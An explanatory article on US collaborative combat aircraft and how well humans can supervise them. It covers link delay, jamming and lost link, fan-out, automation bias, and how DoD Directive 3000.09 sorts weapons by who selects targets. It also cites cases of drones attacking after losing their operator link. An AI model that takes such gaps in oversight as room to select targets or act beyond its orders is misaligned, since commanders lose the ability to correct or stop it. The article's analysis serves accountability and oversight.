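# AI-piloted military aircraft: human oversight, failure, responsibility and access to civil airspace

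## What AI-piloted military aircraft are and how they differ from remotely piloted drones

An AI-piloted aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft whose onboard software chooses its manoeuvres based on general instructions from a person. A remotely piloted aircraft is also uncrewed, but a person on the ground flies it or directs it closely over a radio or satellite link. Most of the large military drones familiar since the 1990s are remotely piloted, including the American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft that the US Air Force uses for surveillance and air strikes. The leading examples of AI-piloted aircraft are collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from the fighters' pilots or another commander. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types of CCA into production.

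A remote pilot decides where a drone goes from minute to minute. The person responsible for an AI-piloted aircraft is a supervisor who gives it tasks and may be able to intervene, while software works out how to carry out those tasks. This difference affects who can catch a mistake before it does harm and who answers for one that nobody catches. Civil aviation authorities also have an interest, because a military jet flying to a training area may need to cross airspace that airliners use.

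An aircraft counts as AI-piloted here if software picks its manoeuvres. That software can be a learned controller, older control software, or both. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, while the older software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

### One order, two aircraft

Suppose a commander wants an aircraft to patrol an area for several hours and watch for intruders.

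An MQ-9 has a crew of two on the ground, a pilot and a sensor operator, who may sit thousands of kilometres away. A separate crew near the runway has traditionally handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, because the delay on a satellite link makes landing by hand hazardous. After take-off, the mission crew takes over by satellite. The pilot plans the route, talks to air traffic controllers, and either steers with a stick or enters waypoints, which are map points that the autopilot flies between. Over the area under surveillance, the pilot chooses the height and the flight pattern, shifts the pattern when cloud blocks the camera, and turns away if another aircraft comes too close. The pilot still chooses each change of path, although nobody has a hand on the stick for much of the flight, because the autopilot can hold a pattern for hours and newer MQ-9s can take off and land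 automatically.

In April 2026, Airmen at Edwards Air Force Base in California operated a YFQ-44A, a CCA from the defence company Anduril, according to *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. They used a ruggedized laptop to upload mission plans and start the taxi and take-off, which the aircraft then performed by itself. They could also use the laptop to send new orders in flight.

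The order to patrol can also come from another aircraft. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a test in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a cockpit interface and a data link to order an MQ-20 Avenger to fly a combat air patrol. On such a patrol, an aircraft holds a pattern over an area so that it can meet intruders. The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics jet that has served as a stand-in for CCA for more than five years. The pilot could also adjust its waypoints or order a tactical manoeuvre, but software on the MQ-20 did the flying. General Atomics' president said the software made independent decisions using the onboard sensors, though the company did not list those decisions.

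In October 2026 an F-22 pilot repeated the exercise with an actual CCA. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that the pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives, which its software interpreted and executed in real time through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The word "controls" in the headline overstates the pilot's role, because the software flew the aircraft.

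The table compares the two patrols. Its CCA entries are reconstructed from these tests because the public accounts leave out much of what the software decides.

| Step in the patrol | MQ-9 | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area and the task | Commander and crew | Commander or fighter pilot |
| Taxi and take-off | Local crew, with automatic take-off on newer aircraft | Software, after an operator starts it |
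| Route and shape of the patrol | Pilot | Software, unless the supervisor moves the waypoints |
| Holding height, speed and heading | Pilot or autopilot | Software |
| Manoeuvring when another aircraft appears | Pilot | Software, within its orders; the supervisor can send a new one |
| Releasing a weapon | Crew, under a commander's authority | A human operator, under Air Force policy |

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

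Engineers divide the software of a CCA into two layers. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft stable and handles takeoff, landing and following a route. Mission autonomy, the layer above it, turns a person's order into tactics and manoeuvres. On the patrol, mission autonomy would work out where to turn, how fast to fly and what to do about a radar contact, then pass the path down to flight autonomy. Flight autonomy would adjust the control surfaces and throttle many times a second to keep the aircraft on that path. Mission autonomy distinguishes a CCA from an MQ-9, which has much of the flight autonomy.

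A test in February 2026 shows how the layers work together. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, Collins Aerospace's mission software, Sidekick, controlled a General Atomics YFQ-42A for more than four hours, translating various commands from an operator on the ground into flight. General Atomics had separately flown "push-button" take-offs and landings on the YFQ-42A using flight autonomy alone. The longest stretch between two commands would be a better measure of oversight than the total time Sidekick was in control, but the magazine doesn't give it.

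Officials and companies use the word "semi-autonomous" for both layers, which makes their claims hard to compare. Anduril described the first flight of its YFQ-44A, in October 2025, as semi-autonomous. In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (12 February 2026), the U.S. Air Force announced that the software company Shield AI had started semi-autonomous flight testing with Anduril on the YFQ-44. A day later, Shield AI said it expected to begin flying its mission software on that aircraft "in the coming months", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. "Semi-autonomous" may therefore mean that software devised the tactics, or only that nobody was steering the aircraft by hand.

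### How one company's software can fly another's aircraft

The Air Force buys the two layers separately. Every supplier of CCA mission software must follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the Air Force that specifies how the parts of the system fit together. Software that conforms to it should work on any conforming aircraft, regardless of who built either one.

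Under this scheme, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force can license mission software from six companies over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its operators' needs.

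Public evidence for interchangeability is still limited. In early 2026, Collins was working with General Atomics, and Shield AI was working with Anduril. This showed the standard in use on two airframes, but did not show either company's software moving to the other airframe. Shield AI's own Hivemind software is a better precedent, since it had already operated on an Airbus helicopter, a US Navy target drone and the MQ-20.

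If the scheme works, a supervisor will no longer be able to predict an aircraft's behaviour from its type. Two identical jets with software from different companies may carry out the same patrol order with different manoeuvres, so a test result applies only to the aircraft and software version tested together. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to the UA.News article *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. A supervisor would then have to learn what each update had changed.

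### How far the aircraft have come

General Atomics and Anduril won contracts to develop their prototypes in April 2024. The U.S. Air Force announced the first flight of the General Atomics aircraft, the YFQ-42A, on 27 August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October 2025, which the company counts as 556 days after development began (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026).

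The names have changed since then. F stands for fighter, Q for uncrewed aircraft and Y for prototype. The Air Force dropped the Y when it ordered production, so the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A became the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, though many reports still use the older designations for the test aircraft. Anduril's jet is called the Fury. General Atomics named its jet Dark Merlin on 23 February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*, and an Air Force photograph from July still carried that name. The jet had become the Vengeance by that September, when *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reported a delivery to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

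The production decision came on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, reported that the contracts cover the first three production lots, with at least 150 aircraft due from the two companies by the end of the decade. The price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said it met or beat a target of one-third the cost of an F-35, or somewhat under $30 million each. Helfrich also said the choice was not affected by the crash of a YFQ-42A that April, which stopped flights of the type for about six weeks.

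The Air Force's plans have grown since the contracts. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reported in September that the service wanted at least 500 CCA by 2032, and another 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9. The long-term aim for CCA remains about 1,000. These plans depend on budgets that Congress has not yet approved. The request for fiscal year 2027 includes $996.5 million to buy CCA and $1.37 billion for research and development.

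The Air Force is also ordering aircraft before their mission software is ready, so they will fly with software that is still in competition. The deadline for the competing software to reach initial operating capability, the point at which a service judges that a unit can begin using a system for real missions, is summer 2027.

Operational Airmen have handled the jets unusually early for a new combat aircraft. The Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up in 2024 to work out tactics for CCA, ran the Edwards flights in April 2026 with help from a test wing. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said that no engineer or test pilot controlled the prototypes on any sortie. Anduril said that the aircraft needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training. Both the unit and Anduril have a stake in the programme, and an Air Force photograph from Edwards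 shows Anduril technicians working on the jet beside the Airmen.

In July the unit took both types to Creech, a base that already hosts MQ-9s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) describes several sorties there alongside crewed aircraft, observed by the Air Force's operational testers and Dutch officers. On 26 October several CCA flew in formation for the first time, using Hivemind as their mission software, and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or of which type. Both types have also fired a missile at a digital target, and both were due at an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). These trials show that ordinary units can launch, task and recover the aircraft. The public accounts omit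 how often a supervisor had to step in, which would be more informative about the software.

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian branch developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, first flew in February 2021, more than four years before either American type. It too is meant to work with crewed aircraft. In trials, operators aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a flying radar and command post, have directed it, so the supervisor of such an aircraft need not be a fighter pilot who is also flying a jet.

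### What "without real-time human oversight" describes today

Real-time human oversight is a person's ability to notice what the aircraft is doing, understand it and change it before harm occurs. CCA today do not fly entire flights without such oversight, although both critics and enthusiasts sometimes describe them that way. In the tests at Edwards, the four-hour Sidekick flight and the F-22 trials, a person on the ground or in another cockpit was giving orders. The U.S. Air Force goes further in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, stating that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times".

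The phrase can be accurate for particular functions during particular periods. Once an operator starts a take-off, software steers the aircraft down the runway. Between one order and the next, which may be seconds or many minutes, mission software chooses each turn without anyone approving it. Whether anyone oversees the aircraft during such a period depends on what the supervisor can see and how quickly a correction can reach the aircraft. A supervisor with a live picture and a working link has oversight even without intervening, but loses it if the picture freezes, even though the aircraft is still following the supervisor's order.

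The Air Force's phrase "at all times" should therefore be read loosely, because taken literally it requires a radio link that never fails. Shield AI advertises that Hivemind lets an aircraft respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention". The two statements are consistent only if command includes an order that the supervisor gave earlier and can no longer change.

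Jamming is the most obvious way to reach that position. A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise. Because signals weaken with the square of distance, a jammer's signal from 20 kilometres away reaches the aircraft a hundred times more strongly than one from an equally powerful transmitter 200 kilometres away. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency offset much of the jammer's advantage, but not reliably all of it. The jamming may also work in only one direction, so that the supervisor can see the aircraft but not redirect it, or can send orders but not see their effect.

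Distance alone can break a radio link, even without enemy interference. Direct radio needs a roughly clear line between the antennas, and the curve of the Earth limits its range to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Two jets at 10,000 metres can therefore communicate up to about 820 kilometres apart, while a ten-metre mast on the ground can reach a jet at 300 metres only within about 84 kilometres. A satellite removes that limit but adds delay. A signal through a geostationary satellite, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second each way, so sending a picture to the operator and a correction back takes almost half a second, before any equipment lag.

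A complete loss of the connection is called lost link. An MQ-9 that loses its link follows a route its crew loaded beforehand. A CCA has mission software on board and could continue its task, which is one of the reasons for building it. Its operators decide how long it may do so, and the Air Force's releases on the production contracts and the missile test give no time limit.

Even with a perfect link, a supervisor may have too little time to intervene. Two jets approaching head-on at 250 metres per second each (about 900 kilometres per hour) close a 10-kilometre gap in 20 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to see the problem, understand how the software is responding, decide that the response is wrong and send a correction while the aircraft still has room to carry it out.

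Supervising several aircraft at once reduces that time further. The Air Force wants CCA partly for what it calls mass, meaning more aircraft than it has pilots to fly, and one supervisor may end up responsible for several. Someone who watches four aircraft in turn, for ten seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for thirty seconds out of every forty, and the head-on encounter could begin and end in those thirty seconds.

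## What it takes for a person to supervise an aircraft that flies itself

Military writers describe a person's role in an automated system in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the system waits for their approval before it acts. A person is on the loop if the system acts without waiting but the person watches and can stop or redirect it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene before the action takes effect, even if someone gave the original order.

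These terms describe a single function better than a whole aircraft. When a CCA flies a patrol, nobody approves or watches each movement of its control surfaces, so people are out of the loop for steering. The supervisor is on the loop for the route, because he or she can follow the aircraft's progress and move its waypoints. Sensors are harder to classify, since who points them is rarely made public. If software aims the radar and chooses which contacts to send back, the supervisor judges everything else from information that the software has already filtered.

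Weapons alone may need two labels. Air Force policy leaves the release decision to a human operator, but when the U.S. Air Force announced its July 2026 missile test, General Dale White said CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These can both be true if a person authorises the shot and software carries out the steps around it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'* reported in January 2025 that Air Force leaders call a human in the loop essential for fast combat aircraft, but the meaning of that claim depends on which function they have in mind.

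The right label can also change in flight. A supervisor who is on the loop for the route is out of the loop while jamming cuts the link, and on the loop again when the link returns.

### The conditions for oversight

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they have information about the aircraft, an understanding of what it is doing, the authority to change its behaviour, a working link to it and enough time to act.

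Information becomes harder to present as one pilot controls more aircraft. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues ran a NASA simulation in which fifteen active-duty drone pilots (sixteen, according to the abstract) controlled one, three or five simulated MQ-9s in busy airspace. The traffic display gave full warnings for only one aircraft at a time. If another of the pilot's aircraft was heading for a conflict, the pilot heard an alert, saw a banner change and had to click on that aircraft before steering it, which added two to three seconds.

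Pilots can also be shown too much. Jason Clark of Raytheon, a defence company working on control of drones from the cockpit, told The War Zone in 2022 that the last thing pilots want is another layer of information to manage (*How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*). *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that pilots working with CCA software at first asked for as much data and control as possible, then for less as their confidence grew. Having less data makes the job easier but removes some of the evidence that would reveal a mistake, so the change is welcome only if the pilots' confidence in the software is justified.

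A clear display does not guarantee that a supervisor understands what an aircraft is doing. Researchers divide situational awareness into three levels, which *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on displays for drone fleets, describes as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor who sees a CCA turn left has reached only the first level. The aircraft may be avoiding traffic, or it may have mistaken an airliner for an intruder and be turning to follow it, and the two turns look alike on a map. Aircraft seem to be harder to understand than ground vehicles. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people had lower awareness and higher workload when they monitored aerial vehicles, partly because they understood less of what was happening. Adding touch signals to the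 visual display improved awareness without raising workload.

Lieutenant Colonel Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, said he would like to ask a large language model what the autonomy software did at a given moment and why, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* (2026). He was describing a debrief after landing, which could help a pilot supervise the next flight. An explanation during a flight would have to arrive within seconds and match what the mission software had actually computed.

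To have authority over the aircraft, a supervisor needs both permission to intervene and a usable command for doing so. A fighter pilot who can move waypoints but can't cancel a task that a ground commander assigned can delay the aircraft's next action but not prevent it. The link has to carry the cancel command as well as the picture the pilot sees.

### The time budget

Even with all of this in place, the correction has to take effect before the harm. The requirement can be written as a sum:

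**noticing + link delay + understanding + deciding + return delay + aircraft response < time until harm**

The link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor, and the return delay is the time the order takes to reach the aircraft. Aircraft response is the time from when the aircraft receives the order until it is out of danger, which is longer than the time it takes to start turning.

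In a slow case, a CCA on patrol is flying at 200 metres per second towards an area it must not enter, 60 kilometres ahead, so the supervisor has 300 seconds. In a fast case, the earlier head-on encounter between two jets, the supervisor has 20 seconds. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Seconds needed for | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60 | 4 |
| Link delay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
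| Understanding | 30 | 4 |
| Deciding | 15 | 3 |
| Return delay | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aircraft response | 20 | 6 |
| **Total** | **125.5** | **17.5** |
| **Time until harm** | **300** | **20** |
| **Margin** | **174.5** | **2.5** |

In the slow case the supervisor could look away for two more minutes and still turn the aircraft back, but in the fast case a three-second glance at another screen would use up the margin. A faster link would hardly help, because the satellite delay adds only half a second, while the supervisor takes eleven seconds to notice, understand and decide.

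Eleven seconds is a fair allowance for a trained pilot with a good alarm to respond. In the NASA simulation, Monk and colleagues measured how long pilots took after an alert to send the first avoiding manoeuvre. For the most urgent alerts, they took an average of 8.6 seconds with one aircraft and 11.2 seconds with five. For milder alerts, which normally allowed 25 to 55 seconds before the aircraft came too close, they averaged 16 to 20 seconds. The pilots kept the required separation in all but three of 265 conflicts, and a late response caused only one of the three failures. This is good evidence that one person can supervise several aircraft at once if an alert tells them when to act.

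The same pilots did much worse on a task without an alarm. They had to circle each target for a set time, tracked with an on-screen stopwatch, and then move on. They overran by an average of 16 seconds with one aircraft, 76 with three and 214 with five. A traffic alarm is possible because engineers can define "too close" in advance and measure it. Nobody has such a definition for a poor tactic, so a supervisor is more likely to notice one by happening to look, as these pilots did when the time had run out.

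### How many aircraft one person can supervise

The usual estimate is called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to check on it and give it a new order:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

If each aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds (the neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (the interaction time), the number one supervisor can handle, called fan-out, is 120 ÷ 30 + 1, or five. While one aircraft flies unattended, the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each of the other four, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again. *FleetScape* describes fan-out in terms of activity time, which here is the whole 150-second cycle. Dividing 150 by 30 also gives five.

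Five aircraft is an upper limit, because it assumes that the supervisor never pauses and that every aircraft needs attention exactly on schedule. In practice, several aircraft can need attention at once, and some have to wait. If both times vary at random around the same averages (exponentially, as in the standard queueing model), an aircraft in a group of five waits an average of about 37 seconds each time it needs attention, compared with about 14 seconds in a group of three. The 37-second wait is nearly twice as long as the entire fast case.

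Emergencies make the queue worse because they often share a cause. Jamming, bad weather or the arrival of enemy fighters can affect all five aircraft at once, and if each takes 30 seconds to deal with, the last one waits two minutes. The NASA pilots faced a milder case, in which two of their aircraft each had a conflict at the same time. They usually dealt first with the aircraft already on the display. They took an average of 30 seconds to respond to the other one, compared with 15 when it was the only aircraft in conflict, and some pilots did not notice the second conflict until its alert became urgent.

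A fighter pilot also has a jet to fly. If that takes half of the pilot's attention, a 30-second interaction lasts 60 seconds and fan-out falls to three. If combat then cuts neglect time to 30 seconds, fan-out falls to one and a half, which in practice means one aircraft. The same pilot with the same software may therefore manage three aircraft on the way to a fight but only one during it.

Civil regulators have been more cautious. American rules for small drones prohibit one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on the automation of uncrewed operations. But the rule concerns direct control, and supervising an aircraft demands much less of a person than flying it.

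### What pilots have managed in tests

Air Force and industry leaders are confident that one pilot can control many aircraft. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said that one fighter could control more CCA than the service had expected, with fairly simple software. The number is classified, but earlier plans ranged from two to five per fighter. Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said on the same day that a pilot could already control eight drones from an F-35. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported both claims without test data. Sending orders to eight aircraft is also easier than noticing that one of them has misinterpreted an order.

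Published experiments mostly support smaller groups. The NASA pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage. They completed more tasks with five, an average of 12.7 against 9.3 with three, but tasks per aircraft fell from 3.1 to 2.5. But they had to direct much of the navigation themselves, which CCA software should make unnecessary. An Oregon State University study funded by the Universities Space Research Association had a more favourable result. Its pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations, according to the university's *Drones for disaster response*.

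In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) studied how many drones a pilot can keep track of. Five military helicopter pilots in a simulator assigned reconnaissance, navigation and attack tasks to up to seven drones, without having to fly the helicopter. They were occasionally told to look at a particular drone on the map, while cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it. The median time rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with three. The researchers, who had expected a limit of five to seven drones, concluded that awareness seemed to decline beyond two. But the median with four drones was 0.54 seconds, and none of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish a limit of two, though it does justify testing more pilots.

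The largest groups supervised by one person come from trials of robot swarms by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *GURU* cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots, though that person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. In one demanding urban experiment over several days, controllers were overloaded only 3 percent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. For a fighter pilot, the timing of the overload matters more than the percentage, because the most aircraft will probably need help at the most dangerous moments. A jet also cannot stop and wait for instructions, as a small robot usually can.

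Trials with actual fighter pilots have so far revealed little about workload. The F-22 pilot in the October 2026 flight directed only one YFQ-44A, and the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* describes another 2026 demonstration, in which a pilot in an F-35 used a tablet to command an MQ-20 during a three-and-a-half-hour flight. The F-35 was on the ground, so the demonstration proved that the connection worked but could not measure how well a pilot divides attention between two jets in the air. A General Atomics vice-president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman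 For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

The Air Force Research Laboratory has run an experiment closer to the real job. *Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes how pilots in a simulator oversaw four uncrewed fighters during two 45-minute missions against air defences. The pilots chose which aircraft to send against each missile site. Sometimes the four aircraft were identical, and sometimes they differed in fuel and weapons. The laboratory recorded the pilots' choices, workload and brain activity, but Myers gave no results.

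### Automation bias

Even a supervisor with enough time to decide can make the wrong decision by trusting the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. It is a particular risk with software that is usually right, because checking it feels like wasted effort.

Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulator company CAE, ran the most relevant recent test, described in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (2025). They put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience into an F-16 simulator, where each directed four collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) from a tablet. In every mission, participants had to sort five radar contacts into real targets and decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each contact, based on combined sensor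 readings from all four CCA. Under the rules, a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the experimenters made the scores wrong. Participants could check the combined score against the readings from each aircraft.

Participants identified the contacts less accurately in missions where the recommendations were wrong, or wrong at first, even though they could reach better evidence with a few taps. That fits automation bias, but they also followed the recommendations less often in those missions, and their trust averaged 2.4 on a five-point scale, against 3.8 when the recommendations were good, or good at first. The experiment had no group working without recommendations, so it does not show how much harm the bad ones did compared with having none.

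More worryingly, accuracy at the start of a mission set the participants' level of trust, which did not change significantly when accuracy changed later. A CCA that performs well on the way to a fight could therefore keep its supervisor's confidence after jamming has corrupted its sensors. The simulator also told participants after each decision whether they had been right. A pilot in combat may wait hours for that feedback, or never get it, and so would have less reason to revise a mistaken level of trust.

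Experience may not protect against this. The pilots scored 3.96 out of five on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology, and the novices scored 3.58. The pilots were also 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

### Is a supervisor in name enough?

The Air Force's assurance that a human operator keeps command "at all times" suggests that assigning a responsible person to each aircraft is enough. A reasonable argument for this is that the leader of a flight of four fighters doesn't steer the other three but is still considered to be in command of them. Clark at Raytheon used this comparison to explain how a pilot should work with CCA.

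Comparing the software to a human wingman helps in estimating the supervisor's workload, but it is a poor guide to oversight. A human wingman can see an airliner that the leader has missed or doubt an order that no longer makes sense, and say so. The leader can supervise loosely because the wingman also exercises judgment. If the software cannot do the same, the supervisor has to supply that judgment, and may not have time to do so when events move quickly. A person who cannot see an error or correct it in time is a supervisor in name only, and naming that person as supervisor does not prevent harm, even if it helps settle who is blamed.

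Defenders of autonomy argue more convincingly that people can set limits before the flight instead of intervening during it. A commander can define the area the aircraft may enter, its minimum height, how long it may continue a task and what it must do if the link fails. Software then applies those limits faster than any supervisor could. *GURU* argues for this division of work, in which people set the mission's intent and constraints, authorise actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft deal with anything urgent. Pilots seem to agree about urgent threats, since about 70 percent of those in the NASA simulation said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance of threats that needed immediate action.

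Requiring a person to approve each manoeuvre to avoid a collision would make the aircraft less safe. The danger is measurable, the correct response rarely depends on the purpose of the mission, and software can react in a fraction of a second.

Limits set before a flight give weaker control when they depend on facts that can change. If a commander authorises attacks on vehicles in an area because it is empty of civilians, and the aircraft arrives three hours later, the order relies on three-hour-old information. A supervisor with a working link could notice that civilians had moved in and withdraw the order. Without a link, the aircraft would have to recognise by itself that the reason for the order no longer applied, which is much harder than staying inside a set of coordinates.

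Even a boundary set in coordinates depends on the aircraft calculating its own position correctly. DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, included trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Without GPS, an aircraft has to estimate its position from other sensors, and it can cross a boundary while its software calculates that it is still inside.

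Limits set beforehand are therefore a form of human control, but they are not real-time oversight and should be tested separately. A military that relies on a supervisor should be able to show that, for the function in question, this person has enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, while supervising as many aircraft as they would in actual use. If there isn't enough time, the safety case depends on the limits, and the military has to show that the aircraft can detect when it is about to break one.

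## Who decides when a weapon is released

When an aircraft carries a missile, the US military relies on both a person's decision and limits that people set in advance. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition, sets the rules for combining the two. It covers the design, testing and use of weapons with some autonomy, including guided missiles and armed drones. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft, so it does not cover a CCA on an unarmed patrol, however autonomous the aircraft is.

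The directive sorts weapons by how much a person has decided before the attack, and requires more approval for those that leave more to software. It bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, told reporters so on the day of its release and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

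An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator after someone activates it. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group to attack, and engaging it means attacking it.

An operator-supervised weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon. It selects and attacks targets by itself, but it is designed to let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions.

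A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank possible targets, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to its target. The operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but approving an attack on any jet of a given model would leave the selection to the software.

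The directive's definition of "semi-autonomous" concerns only who selects the targets, so it is narrower than the term's meaning in company announcements about first flights. An aircraft could take off, cross a country and return without any orders from the ground, and still be a semi-autonomous weapon system if a person had selected what it attacked.

### A target that moves after the link fails

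Suppose a fighter pilot approves an attack by a CCA on one enemy aircraft, and jamming cuts the link before the CCA fires. The enemy aircraft then changes course. At 250 metres per second, after two minutes it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last reported position, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres.

If the CCA's radar has tracked the enemy aircraft without a break, the attack is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected this target and the definition allows software to track it and time the shot. Nobody can withdraw the approval any more, but the definition does not require a way to do so.

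The case is harder if the CCA loses the track and later finds an aircraft in that circle. Its software has to determine whether this is the aircraft the pilot approved. If the CCA attacks because the contact is the same type of aircraft, or merely looks hostile, it has selected a new target and is acting as an autonomous weapon. But the definition depends on what the system is *intended* to do, so officials could also describe a wrong match as a malfunction in a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive sets no minimum level of certainty for treating two radar contacts as the same aircraft.

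The CCA would not fit the operator-supervised category well during the outage. The category requires that an operator be able to end an attack even when the system fails, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A supervisor who can intervene only by radio loses that ability in one of the situations where the category requires it.

When a commander approves an attack on a group of targets and the group then scatters, it may be unclear what the approval still covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged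 to the formation, and according to the article, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. This problem doesn't arise when the target is one aircraft, because the CCA has either found the right one or it hasn't.

Drones have already attacked without a working link to an operator. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose the final target groups on Russian airfields, and the drones had onboard software that could continue the attack if they lost the radio signal. Parked aircraft are much easier to attack this way than a moving jet, because the operator's choice of target stays accurate for longer. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts called them fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

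### What the directive requires when communications fail

Under the 2012 edition, if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, the weapon was not allowed to select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition has no separate rule for lost communications, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result.

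The directive's general requirement is that a weapon complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Without a link to an operator, it cannot get that input, so it must end the attack.

In the example, suppose the pilot approved an attack within five minutes and inside a marked area. If the enemy aircraft leaves that area, the CCA has to break off, even if it has tracked the right aircraft throughout. If the enemy aircraft is still inside the area after four minutes, the CCA may fire. The directive sets no limit on the length of an approval or the size of the area, so a commander who chose eight hours and an entire sea would comply with the wording but give up most of the protection. The directive also states that reducing failures does not mean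 avoiding all risk by never attacking.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons in every category must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's setting. For example, a ship's crew has a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while there may be days to consider an attack on a building.

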